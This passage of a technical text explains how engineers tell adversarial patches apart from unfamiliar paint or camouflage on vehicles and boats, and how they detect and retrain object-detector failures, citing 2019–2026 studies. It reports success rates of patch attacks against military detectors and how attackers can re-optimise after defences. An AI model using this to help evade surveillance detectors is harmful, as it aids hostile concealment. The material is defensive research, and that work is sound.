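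In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) examined attacks on shore cameras used to detect hostile uncrewed boats. The attacks added computed patches to the hulls in photographs. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector (white-box access), the patches hid 6 of 33 boats (18%) from a small YOLO model and 8 of 35 (23%) from a large one. These counts exclude boats that the viewing conditions alone would have hidden, but they do not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the hull. With so few boats, each one changes the rate by about 3 percentage points.

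None of 420 attempts made a detector label a hostile boat as a harmless type. This matters because a boat that the camera misses still appears on radar, and a radar track without a matching box can trigger an alarm. Disguising the whole boat as a fishing vessel could avoid that alarm. Such a disguise is not a computed pattern, and it is not a novel appearance either, because the detector may know fishing vessels well. More training images may not help, since a real fishing vessel and a good copy can look the same but need different labels. Reifschneider therefore compares the boat's apparent type with its speed and course.

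### Rearranging the pattern and changing the detector

Shuffling or recolouring a pattern shows whether its effect depends on its exact design. A truck in green and white stripes should look about as unfamiliar as one in black and white, so a failure caused by novelty should usually survive the change. The effect of the Voronoi patterns did not survive a full change of colours, because average precision rose to about the level of the random patterns even though the optimised layout was kept. Changing one colour had a smaller effect, of up to about 17 points.

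Recolouring can also make an object look more familiar. If brown and green stripes cause fewer misses than black and white ones, this may be because the training images contain many brown and green trucks. The engineer should therefore remeasure the pattern's distance from the training images after altering it. Shuffling has a similar problem, since it can add edges or break up large areas of colour.

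Testing unrelated detectors can also help tell the two apart. An unfamiliar appearance should cause errors in many detectors trained on similar images, while an optimised pattern may depend on details of one model. Reifschneider's patches, made using one YOLO model, hid 18% to 29% of boats from a YOLO model of a different size, but only 5% to 8% from RT-DETR, which has a different design.

A failure limited to one detector is a reason to suspect an optimised attack, but a failure across many detectors could come from either an attack or an unfamiliar appearance, because an attack optimised against one detector can also work on others. RAUCA was optimised against YOLOv3, yet it reduced DETR's score to zero in all nine kinds of weather. The Voronoi patterns were optimised against one version of YOLOv10 and lowered the scores of a range of YOLO models by 37 points on average, with individual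 losses from 18 to 51.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

The last test is to fine-tune the detector on a few examples and see whether the gap closes. The method comes from research on language models. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) examined why models that scored well on standard tests did badly on "challenge" sets, which are collections of altered examples that people still find easy. The cause might be that the original training data lacked such examples, or that the models were unable to handle them.

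Their procedure has three steps:

1. Split the challenge set into a small training part and a test part. Test the model on the original test set and on the challenge test set. The difference is the performance gap.
2. Continue training the model on the challenge examples. Stop when its score on a separate set of original examples has not improved for five passes through the data.
3. Run both tests again. Repeat with different numbers of challenge examples, because the result may depend on how many the model sees.

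Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

| Original test | Challenge test | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Score stays high | Score rises to about the same level | The original training data lacked variety |
| No change | No change | This type of model has a weakness that the examples cannot repair |
| Score falls | Score may or may not rise | The new examples conflict with the old ones, or have peculiarities of their own |

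They found all three. In one task, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and adding "and true is true" to the second sentence caused many errors. Fine-tuning on 100 such examples, fewer than 0.03% of the number in the original training set, closed more than 90% of the gap for a model called ESIM, and its score on ordinary sentences stayed high. The original data had contained too few sentences of this kind.

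Fine-tuning on spelling mistakes gave the second outcome. It closed little of the gap, even for a version of ESIM that also processed each word letter by letter, and it did not lower performance on the original test.

Questions involving numbers gave the third outcome. Fine-tuning on one hundred examples fully closed ESIM's gap, but its score on the original test fell substantially. The model had probably not learned arithmetic, since a few simple rules were enough to answer over 80% of the whole challenge set correctly. For example, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than" in 35% of the challenge examples, and 95% of those had the same answer. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found a similar trade-off in a model that judges whether a statement follows from a table, where fine-tuning on altered examples improved the results on them but lowered the scores on the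 original tests.

For striped trucks, the original test set would contain ordinary trucks and the challenge set would contain striped ones. The engineer would compare miss rates on the two sets at the threshold in use. If retraining closes the gap and the detector still finds ordinary trucks, the training images were the problem. If nothing improves, the cause may be something else, such as trucks that cover too few pixels. If the detector starts missing ordinary trucks, the new images may lack variety, perhaps because they all show the same road.

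Liu and colleagues note that their method assumes a fairly balanced mix of answers, because a model that sees mostly one answer may learn to give it every time. A folder of striped trucks has only one class, so a detector fine-tuned on it could learn to label anything with stripes as a truck. That detector would still have a very low miss rate on the challenge set. The fine-tuning images therefore also need to include other striped objects and ordinary scenes.

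One score is not enough to judge the effect of fine-tuning. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts with a driving model trained in a simulator and fine-tunes it on 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 real images from the target city. With 20,000 images, fine-tuning closed 75% of the gap in planned-route stability between this model and one trained on real data, and cut the error in following the correct path from 8.0 to 1.4 metres. But after 1,000 images, the model had become 2.4 times as sensitive to darkened images and 3.4 times as sensitive to compressed ones, and those gaps did not close. Part of the improvement in stability came from the model relying less on the camera, since replacing the picture with plain grey changed the planned route less than it had before fine-tuning.

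Inoculation shows whether a detector can learn a pattern, but not where the pattern came from. An attack printed on film or cloth is as fixed as a coat of paint, so retraining on images of either can close the performance gap. In the experiments of Bayer and colleagues, every detector retrained on optimised patches did better than the original detector against patches optimised for the original. To tell an adaptive attack from a fixed appearance, an engineer has to consider what the attacker could do next.

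### Attackers who can optimise again

The difference is clearest in what each kind of training minimises. Let x be an image, y its correct boxes and labels, f the detector, θ its parameters and L the loss. Let p be the change that a new coat of paint makes to the image. Retraining on the painted objects looks for

min over θ of the average of L(f_θ(x + p), y)

Adversarial training, the standard defence against optimised attacks, looks for

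min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

where δ is any change within the attacker's limits, such as a patch of a certain size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes this as two nested problems. The inner one finds a change that makes the loss high, and the outer one adjusts the parameters to reduce that high loss. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, apply it to detectors by confining the strongest changes to areas inside the objects' boxes.

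The truck's paint p stays the same however often the engineer changes the detector's parameters θ, but the most harmful δ depends on θ, so a different pattern may become the worst one after each retraining. A low loss on one printed pattern does not limit how high the loss can be on the others. The formula is a little stricter than a printed attack requires, because it allows a different δ for every image.

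Bayer and colleagues retrained a YOLOv10 detector on patches, optimised new patches against the retrained detector, and repeated the cycle for several rounds. Each new patch took about 3.5 hours to compute on a powerful graphics card. When each round of retraining used only the latest patch, the new patches were on average much more harmful than the first ones. Detectors retrained on only the latest patches could also become weaker against earlier ones. Keeping all the old patches in the training data helped, but performance only partly recovered to the level measured with plain grey squares. In the experiments with one new patch per round, precision on people without patches stayed at 58 or 59.

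More general training can do better. Li and colleagues trained detectors on images that combined strong changes in small areas with faint changes over the whole image. They chose the small areas where a change would affect the loss most. They then optimised attacks against each defended detector. The table gives average precision for finding people at an IoU of 0.5.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Attack patch | First clothing pattern | Second clothing pattern |
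|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Li and colleagues | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training with square patches alone gave scores of only 1.6 and 0.8 against the two clothing patterns, so protection against one kind of attack may do little against another. Ten defences without adversarial training, such as finding and masking suspicious areas, scored at most 6 against either clothing pattern. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) also found that attackers who account for a defence can often get around it, though some defences were more resistant than others.

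Even the best detector in the table remains far less accurate on patterned clothing than on ordinary photographs. Classifiers show a similar gap. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, classified 93.6% of normal images correctly but only 75.28% under attack. Across four benchmarks, robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on normal images than ordinary models with the same or a similar design. The attacks in these benchmarks slightly change every pixel, so the figures are not estimates for painted trucks.

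Another defence is to keep changing the detector. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly generates slightly different detectors for each video frame and combines their results, so an attacker cannot know exactly which ones to optimise against. On a small onboard computer, running ten detectors instead of one reduced the speed from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4, so a faster version uses the group only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. This unpredictability helps against an attacker who adapts to the detectors, but zebra stripes can cause a failure without anyone knowing a detector's parameters.

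### Patterns chosen by trial and error

Someone may choose a pattern by trying several designs and keeping the one that causes the most errors, so the pattern is neither random nor computed. Hopson, Boonthum-Denecke and Mkpong-Ruffin (2026), in *Study of AI Object Detection*, picked giraffe and cheetah patterns because animals with patterned coats had confused a detector in earlier tests. They laid these patterns over photographs of a horse, a cow, a dog and an elephant. When a full giraffe pattern covered the horse, YOLOv8 labelled it "giraffe" with a confidence of 0.89, compared with 0.90 for "horse" without the pattern. The newer YOLOv11 also called the horse a giraffe. YOLOv8 still labelled the cow and elephant correctly, with confidence scores of at least 0.90.

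The experiment used only one photograph of each animal, so it shows that such errors occur but can't show how often. It also shows why the shuffling test can mislead. The detector had probably learned to associate the recognisable arrangement of a giraffe's coat with giraffes. Shuffling that arrangement might therefore restore the label "horse", even though nobody had computed the pattern to cause the error.

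Trying many designs and keeping the most harmful is a weak form of optimisation. Suppose random paint patterns raise a detector's miss rate by 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points and a bell-shaped distribution. The most harmful of 10 patterns would raise it by about 10 points, the most harmful of 100 by about 13, and the most harmful of 1,000 by about 15. Each tenfold increase in the number of patterns brings a smaller gain. An optimiser with access to the detector's parameters can find far more harmful patterns because it can calculate how to change every part of the pattern at each step.

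Trial and error becomes more dangerous when people can test more designs and learn more from each attempt. Someone with a copy of the detector can test thousands of designs on a computer. A crew that only sees which painted trucks survive learns very little from each one, since a truck may survive for many reasons besides its paint. After the defenders retrain the detector, both have to start testing again because their old results may no longer apply.

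An engineer can check whether someone is choosing patterns for their effect on the detector by comparing each new pattern that appears after retraining with a fresh set of random patterns. Deliberate choice is likely if the new patterns repeatedly do more harm than nearly all the random ones.

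## Noticing the new appearance and collecting images of it

Someone has to notice that the detector is failing before anyone can test a suspect pattern. Misses are harder to notice than false detections, which leave a box that an operator can check. When a detector misses a striped truck, it outputs no box, class name or confidence score, just as it would for an empty road.

The same problem limits software that flags unfamiliar objects, because most of it works on boxes that the detector has already drawn. *FindMeIfYouCan* examined the standard benchmark for such software, a set of photographs of objects outside the detector's class list. A common detector trained on street scenes drew no box above its threshold in 59% of the images from one collection. The usual measures skip those images, so published results for that collection describe only the other 41%. A tool that needs a box will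 also skip a striped truck that the detector misses.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

When a detector draws a box, or when a classifier processes the whole image, the numbers the model computes may be usable as a warning that the appearance is unfamiliar. Researchers often compare such warning scores by AUROC, the chance that a score rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, where guessing gives 50%.

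The simplest warning is a low maximum softmax probability, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed as a baseline:

MSP(x) = max over i of [e^(f_i) / Σ_j e^(f_j)]

where f_i is the model's raw score for class i. This probability depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose a model with three classes gives one image the raw scores 10, 4 and 4, and another image 6, 0 and 0. The maximum softmax probability is 0.995 for both, although every raw score is lower for the second image.

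The energy score keeps the information about the overall level:

E(x) = −log Σ_j e^(f_j)

The energy is about −10 for the first image and −6 for the second, and a higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) give a real example from a network trained to recognize ten classes of animals and vehicles. A familiar picture had a softmax probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a photograph of a house number had a softmax probability of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. They then set a threshold for each measure so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. On average across six collections of unfamiliar images, the softmax test wrongly accepted 51% of the images and the energy test wrongly accepted 33%.

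Both scores are computed only from the class scores, so they miss any unfamiliar input that the model confidently assigns to a known class. This may happen with stripes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), scores of this type did about as well as guessing at separating close-up photographs of striped surfaces from ordinary ImageNet photographs. The close-ups show textures rather than vehicles, but the result is a reason to doubt that stripes alone will make a model less confident.

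A third method compares features instead of class scores. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, take the list of features φ(x) from just before the network's last step and scale it to length 1:

z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

They do the same for every training image and measure the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest training image:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖

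An image with a large distance counts as unfamiliar. The engineer needs only familiar images to set the threshold, choosing it so that, for example, 95% of them pass. With k = 50 and the same ten classes of animals and vehicles, 29% of unfamiliar images passed this test, compared with 38% for the energy test and 58% for the softmax test on the same network.

The distance can only reflect features that the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. A related distance, measured from the average features of each class, detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. The opposite problem occurs when the distance includes so many features unrelated to the change that they obscure the few related ones.

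How well a method detects a new appearance can depend on colour. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied a classifier for skin lesions, which are mostly reddish, and tried to flag photographs with ink marks on the skin. For one common distance score, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although black ink looks less like what the classifier had learned. Most of the 40 methods they tested did worse when a mark's colour differed from that of the object of interest. They think this is because many distance scores give little weight to features that vary a lot among the training images, and the colour changes mainly affected such features. A method that flags brown paint may therefore miss black and white stripes.

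Small changes in appearance are the hardest to flag. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that standard scores were close to random when known objects changed only slightly. Several distance scores did much better on artistic renditions of the objects.

Flagging a new appearance also conflicts with coping with it. A good truck detector gives a striped truck the same features as a plain one, so a distance score can't distinguish them. Training a model to be unsure about unfamiliar images pushes it to treat the two trucks differently. When Li and colleagues trained a small classifier this way, its accuracy on known objects with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%.

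In detectors, the size of the box complicates the comparison, because small boxes have different features from large ones even when they show the same kind of object. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, therefore rank each box only against familiar boxes of similar size, and treat boxes cut off by the edge of the image separately. If n reference boxes are available, the rank is

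u = (1 + number of reference boxes that look at least as unfamiliar) / (n + 1)

Flagging every box with a rank u below 0.05 falsely flags at most about 5% of familiar boxes in each size group, provided the reference boxes resemble those that occur in use. In one example, a detector labelled a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. The giraffe's rank was 0.002, while a real horse's was 0.92.

The method's AUROC was between 91.5% and 97.5% on the standard benchmark. However, the benchmark's unfamiliar objects belong to new classes, and their photographs come from different collections than those of the familiar objects, so a method can score well partly by detecting differences in photographic style. This method also needs the detector to draw a box around the object, so it could catch a striped truck that the detector labels a "bus" but not one that the detector misses.

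### Predicting missed objects

A monitor for misses has to work from the whole image or from the detector's internal features. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built one for people missed by YOLOv8. They ran the detector on tens of thousands of labelled photographs and marked each photograph as unsafe if the detector had missed anyone in it. They then trained a second model on these marks. It combines YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and produces two lists of 64 numbers, a and b. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between them:

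s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Training makes the two lists point in the same direction for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones. In use, the monitor rejects every image that scores below a threshold. The threshold is set so that the monitor wrongly rejects 5% of the safe images in an ordinary validation set.

The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted, and each monitor's AUROC for telling safe images from unsafe ones. The changed styles are cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and bad weather.

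| Monitor | People found, ordinary photographs (%) | People found, changed styles (%) | AUROC, ordinary (%) | AUROC, changed styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 29.1 | – | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1 | 32.8 | 54.3 | 68.9 |
| ViM (another feature score) | 65.5 | 32.4 | 53.3 | 66.2 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 84.5 | 34.2 | 92.9 | 80.3 |

The monitor works well on ordinary photographs, but the unfamiliarity scores hardly help there. Most misses on these photographs involve people who are small or partly hidden, which is not unusual in the training data. The monitor withholds difficult images but doesn't improve the detector, so the system still needs a way to handle those images, such as slowing the car or asking a person.

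The changed styles are closer to the problem of new paint, and the monitor is much less useful on them. The detector missed about two thirds of the people even in the images the monitor accepted. On sketches, ViM did better, with 34.1% of people found against 29.5%. Zimmermann and colleagues' results show 34.2% of people found in new visual styles, although their conclusion puts the figure at about 85% there too. With an AUROC of 80.3%, the monitor still seems to rank images fairly well, so a different threshold might help, but choosing one would require labelled images of the new style.

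Results from a different kind of detector show how many false alarms to expect. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests monitors for a driving system that finds objects with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Using a low top confidence score as the warning sign gave an AUROC of 43.6%, worse than guessing. Scans with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which usually raises the top score. A nearest-neighbour monitor reached 61.7%, and the best monitor, which used the detector's internal features from four successive scans, reached 70.4%.

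To catch 95% of the scans with a miss, that monitor also had to flag 76% of the scans without one. Of the 6,019 test scans, 918 contained a miss, so the monitor would raise about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. If it had to catch only half the scans with a miss, it would flag 24% of those without one, and nearly three out of four alarms would still be false. A car could not stop for every alarm at this rate, but the alarms could help decide which recordings a person should review first.

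### A second sensor or a human reviewer

Comparing the camera with a sensor that does not depend on paint can also reveal a miss. If LiDAR finds a truck-sized object where the camera's detector has drawn no box, one of the two is wrong. Reifschneider's proposal to check shore cameras against radar uses the same principle.

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately on the same street scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Their counts show how many of the camera detector's misses LiDAR could reveal.

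| Objects | Missed by camera (%) | Share of those misses found by LiDAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6 | 42 |
| Trucks | 50.6 | 48 |
| Traffic cones | 53.0 | 27 |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7 | 72 |
| Beyond 50 metres | 77.1 | 24 |

LiDAR revealed most of the camera's misses at close range but only a quarter of those beyond 50 metres, where few laser pulses return from each object. These objects looked normal, so the camera usually missed them for other reasons, such as distance. LiDAR might reveal a larger share of misses caused by paint, which hardly changes the shape that LiDAR measures, but branches and nets do change that shape. Cao and colleagues counted only real objects, so their figures do not show how many disagreements between camera and LiDAR would be LiDAR false alarms.

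If a system has only a camera, a person needs to look at some of its images, including those in which the detector drew no boxes. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), annotators took 1.3 to 3.5 seconds on average to check an image for one class of object, so a reviewer could check 1,000 images for trucks in 20 minutes to an hour. If one image in 500 shows a striped truck, a random sample of 1,000 has an 86% chance of including at least one. A monitor can speed up the search by putting suspicious images first, but part of the sample should remain random because the monitor may fail on the same paint as the detector.

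### Real photographs and the cost of labelling

Once someone has noticed the new appearance, the most direct source of training images is the object itself. *Rapid Object Annotation* (2024) describes the usual procedure when the engineer has access to the object, which is to film it from many angles with a phone, draw boxes on the frames, and fine-tune a detector. Drawing the boxes takes by far the most human time.

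Labeling a box still takes only seconds. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average of four seconds per box, plus one second to move to the next image. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, drawing or correcting a box took between 6.3 and 11.6 seconds. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) cites a commercial service's price of $0.036 per box.

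At these rates, labelling 3,000 photographs with one truck each would take 4 to 10 hours, or cost about $108. Humphreys estimates that retraining needs thousands of images of striped trucks. The main difficulty is therefore finding the images, since the trucks are on roads in Russian-held territory. Labelling takes longer in crowded scenes, because every object on the class list needs a box. With ten objects per image and four seconds per box, 3,000 images would take about 33 hours.

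Skipping some boxes to save time is risky because an object without a box counts as background during training. A striped truck that the annotator leaves unboxed therefore trains the detector to ignore striped trucks.

Software can draw most of the boxes. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* estimates that automatic labelling takes about 1/5,000 as long as human labelling and costs about 1/100,000 as much as a commercial service. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) describes a compromise in which Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a written description, draws the boxes and people check the class names. For a new appearance, people also need to look for missing boxes, because the labelling software may not have been trained on that appearance either.

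Video provides many images, but most are nearly the same. A one-minute video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 frames of one truck on one road in the same light. If an engineer adds all of them to 100 separate photographs of other striped trucks, the video supplies 95% of the new examples and dominates the loss. The detector can then lower its loss by learning that particular truck or road. The engineer also has to keep all the frames from one video in either the training set or the test set, or the test will contain near-copies of the training images.

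A sensible remedy is to take a few frames from each of many films. For a detector of small drones in thermal video, *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection* (2026) describes reducing 31,192 frames to 2,756 by taking evenly spaced frames from each of 65 films. Without this thinning, a similar number of frames would have covered only 7 to 11 films.

The best way to choose frames from a film depends on how many the annotator can label. *Sampling Strategies for Efficient Training of Deep Learning Object Detection Algorithms* (2025) compared evenly spaced frames with frames that differed most from the ones before them. With a third of the frames labelled, even spacing gave an mAP of 51.2, against 32.8 for the frames with the most change. With half of them (70 frames) labelled, choosing by change did best, at 72.5, probably because it added rare viewpoints. Random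 choice did worst at both sizes. A film this short is weak evidence for a general rule, but even spacing is a reasonable default when labels are few.

### Simulated and edited images

If real photographs are scarce, an engineer can render a 3D model of the object with the new paint. A simulator can show the truck from any angle and in any weather, and it can generate exact boxes automatically because the truck's position is already recorded in the program. But rendered images differ from photographs in many small ways, so an effect measured on them may not carry over to real objects. For example, the camouflage film tested by Di and colleagues did far less harm on the real car than in simulation.

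The alternative is to start from real photographs of ordinary trucks and change only the trucks' surface. Image-editing models can now do this from a written instruction such as "cover the vehicle with leafy branches". The road, the light and the camera remain real, and if the model leaves the vehicle in place, the original class name is still correct. Stein and colleagues cite earlier work in which generated images helped detectors more reliably than photorealistic 3D simulation when few real images were available. But an editing model can only add an appearance it has learned to generate.

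### The TNO camouflage study

Stein and colleagues, mostly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested this method in a September 2026 study. They started with the same 360 photographs of plain vehicles used to train the detector that dropped 30 points on camouflage. That detector was a version of Grounding DINO.

The researchers used two editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev, to add foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers to the training photographs. Grounding DINO drew new bounding boxes on the edited images, and a person corrected false or missing ones. Each edited image kept the vehicle type of the original. Each experiment's training set contained 1,080 edited images. To keep these from dominating, the researchers repeated the plain photographs until the edited images made up a quarter, half or three quarters of the total. They also tested a set made up entirely of edited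 images. They trained every detector three times and averaged the results.

The 303 test images were real photographs of camouflaged vehicles: 93 with foliage, 141 with netting and 69 with multi-spectral covers. They show only seven of the 15 vehicle types, and those with multi-spectral covers show only four.

As a control, Stein and colleagues drew parallel black bars across the training photographs, covering between 20% and 40% of each image. The bars hide parts of the vehicle but look nothing like camouflage. If training with the bars helped as much as training with the edited images, the realistic look of the edits would add nothing.

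In another experiment, they fine-tuned the Qwen editing model on pairs of images with and without camouflage. They had real photographs of camouflaged vehicles but none of the same vehicles uncovered, so they made the uncovered images by using Qwen to remove the camouflage. There were 37 pairs for foliage, 24 for netting and only 14 for multi-spectral covers.

The table gives mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Edited or barred images make up a quarter of the training set in every row but the last.

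| Added to the plain photographs | Plain | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen edits | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen edits, half the set | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

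Qwen's edits raised the score by 20.1 points on foliage and 14.4 on netting, although the detector's training set contained no real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Across all camouflage, the edits closed 13.1 points of the original 29.8-point gap, leaving 16.7 points, or 56%. Relative to the same score for plain vehicles, 38% of the gap remained for foliage and 45% for netting.

The black bars closed 5.8 points of the overall gap, or 19% of it. This was 44% of the gain from Qwen's edits, so a good part of the edits' benefit probably came from practice with partly hidden vehicles. Realism mattered much more for foliage, where the edits gained 20.1 points and the bars gained 4.5. Using both gave 69.9 overall, the same as the edits alone.

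Multi-spectral covers were harder to imitate. Qwen's first edits lowered the score on them from 75.4 to 70.9, probably because its training data included few such covers and it drew them badly. After Qwen was fine-tuned on the 14 pairs, its edits raised the score to 79.8, which was 4.4 points above the detector trained only on plain photographs. That still left 6.8 points, or 61%, of the original 11.2-point gap. The gain required half the training images to be edited, and with that mixture the score across all camouflage was 5 points lower than with Qwen's original edits. With a quarter of the images edited, the gain on multi-spectral covers was only 1.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

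Training on too many edited images made the detector worse. A detector trained only on Qwen's edits scored 54.9 on camouflaged vehicles, slightly below one trained only on plain photographs, and 72.4 on plain vehicles. One trained only on Flux's edits scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on plain ones. Stein and colleagues attribute this to the detector learning to rely on small flaws that the editing models leave in their images and that real photographs lack. About 10% of the edited images had obvious faults, such as a missing or enlarged gun barrel, but removing these images made no consistent difference.

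The published gains may be slightly too high because the best mixtures of plain and edited images were identified by their scores on the test photographs. The study also reports only mAP, so it does not show how many vehicles the detector would miss at a fixed threshold.

Zebra stripes may be easier to add than multi-spectral covers, because editing models have probably learned from many pictures of zebras and striped objects. An engineer could check this by comparing a few edited trucks with the photographs from June 2026. If the edits look wrong, a handful of real photographs may help correct the editing model, as the 14 pairs did. Stein and colleagues did not add those 14 real photographs to the detector's training set, so it is unknown whether they would have helped as much there.

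## Retraining on the new appearance

Once an engineer has pictures of the new look, real or edited, they can change what the training program minimises. Let L_old be the detector's average loss on the original kind of image, and L_new its average loss on images of the new appearance. Retraining looks for the parameters θ that minimise

(1 − a) × L_old(θ) + a × L_new(θ)

where a is the share of new images in the mixture. In the original training a was 0, so a detector could miss every striped truck without raising its loss. As soon as a is above 0, those misses count.

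### Why one model can fit both

Adding a second goal often makes a model worse at the first. This is less of a risk with repainting, because the correct labels stay the same. If one set of parameters minimises both losses, it also minimises their mixture for any value of a.

For example, the two-feature truck detector's score was sigmoid(3 × shape + 4 × paint − 4), which gave normal trucks 0.95 and repainted trucks 0.27. A common loss is −ln(score) for a truck and −ln(1 − score) for anything else. Suppose half the old images show normal trucks and half show empty fields. The average loss on these images is 0.03 for both the original weights and the alternative, sigmoid(7 × shape − 4). On repainted trucks, the loss is 1.31 with the original weights and 0.05 with the alternative. With a = 0.25, the average loss on the mixture is 0.35 for the original weights and 0.04 for the alternative. Training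 on the mixture, unlike training on the old images alone, therefore favours the alternative, which gives normal and repainted trucks the same score of 0.95.

Training gets there in small steps. With this loss, each step changes a feature's weight in proportion to

(correct answer − score) × feature

where the correct answer is 1 for a truck and 0 for anything else. The constant changes in the same way, as if it were the weight of a feature that always equals 1. A repainted truck has a shape value of 1 and a paint value of 0, so its error of 0.73 raises the weight on shape but leaves the weight on paint alone. To lower the weight on paint, the training set needs something that has the usual paint but is not a truck, such as the green shed. The middle column below gives the scores after two steps of size 1, each using one repainted truck and one shed.

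| Object | Original weights | After two steps | Weights 7 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal truck | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Repainted truck | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Green shed | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Empty field | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The two steps raise the weight on shape from 3 to 4.24 and lower the weight on paint from 4 to 3.07. At a threshold of 0.5, the software now detects the repainted truck and rejects the shed. A real detector has no single parameter for paint, but retraining likewise increases the influence of features that repainting leaves unchanged relative to those it alters.

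### When the argument fails

Retraining can only shift weight onto features that are still visible. Suppose trucks and buses are equally common and stand under identical covers that hide everything. The best possible score for "truck" is then 0.5 on every covered vehicle, and the model will mislabel half of them however many images the engineer collects. In Ben-David's formula, λ is large in this case.

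Real coverings fall between paint and a complete cover. Stein and colleagues suggest that foliage and netting did the most harm to their detector because they break up a vehicle's outline. Multi-spectral covers, which did less harm, mostly change the surface and leave the shape intact. By that reasoning, failures caused by zebra paint should be among the easier ones to fix by retraining, at least when the truck is large enough in the picture to show its shape.

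One experiment shows how much the type of change matters. For *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues invented six artificial distortions that hardly ever occur in pictures on the web, then fine-tuned a large classifier on more than 336,000 images with these distortions. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in percent, at choosing among 16 everyday categories.

| Distortion | Before | After |
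|---|---|---|
| Brightness changed in a checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Shifted strips and colours ("glitches") | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Picture redrawn as bent vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Mosaic made of other pictures | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Overlaid stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| None | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Fine-tuning removed 87% of the errors on vertical lines, which keep the picture's colours and rough layout. It removed 57% of the errors on stickers, which cover parts of the object with pieces of other images, and the classifier still got a third of those pictures wrong. Each figure is an average over five strengths of distortion. The designers set the strongest so high that people or an ordinary classifier could only guess, so some of the remaining errors are on pictures that no longer contain enough information to classify them.

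The argument also fails if the new appearance makes one class look like another. Suppose all the new images show hostile boats disguised as perfect copies of fishing vessels, labelled "hostile", and a tenth of the old images show real fishing vessels. With a = 0.1, copies make up 10% of the mixture and real vessels 9%. The two look identical, so the score for "hostile" that minimises the loss is the same for both, 0.10/0.19, or 0.53. With a = 0.05, it is 0.34. If a score above 0.5 counts as hostile, the model mislabels the real vessels in the first case and the copies in the second, and no value of a makes it label both correctly.

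### Choosing the share of new images

The engineer sets *a* by choosing how often the training program draws an image with the new appearance, so *a* can differ from the share of such images in the collection. Stein and colleagues had three edited images for every plain photograph, so they had to repeat each photograph nine times to bring the edited share down to 25%. The table gives mAP for training sets with different shares of Qwen's edits or of photographs with black bars.

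| Share of altered images (%) | Qwen edits: camouflaged | Qwen edits: plain | Black bars: camouflaged | Black bars: plain |
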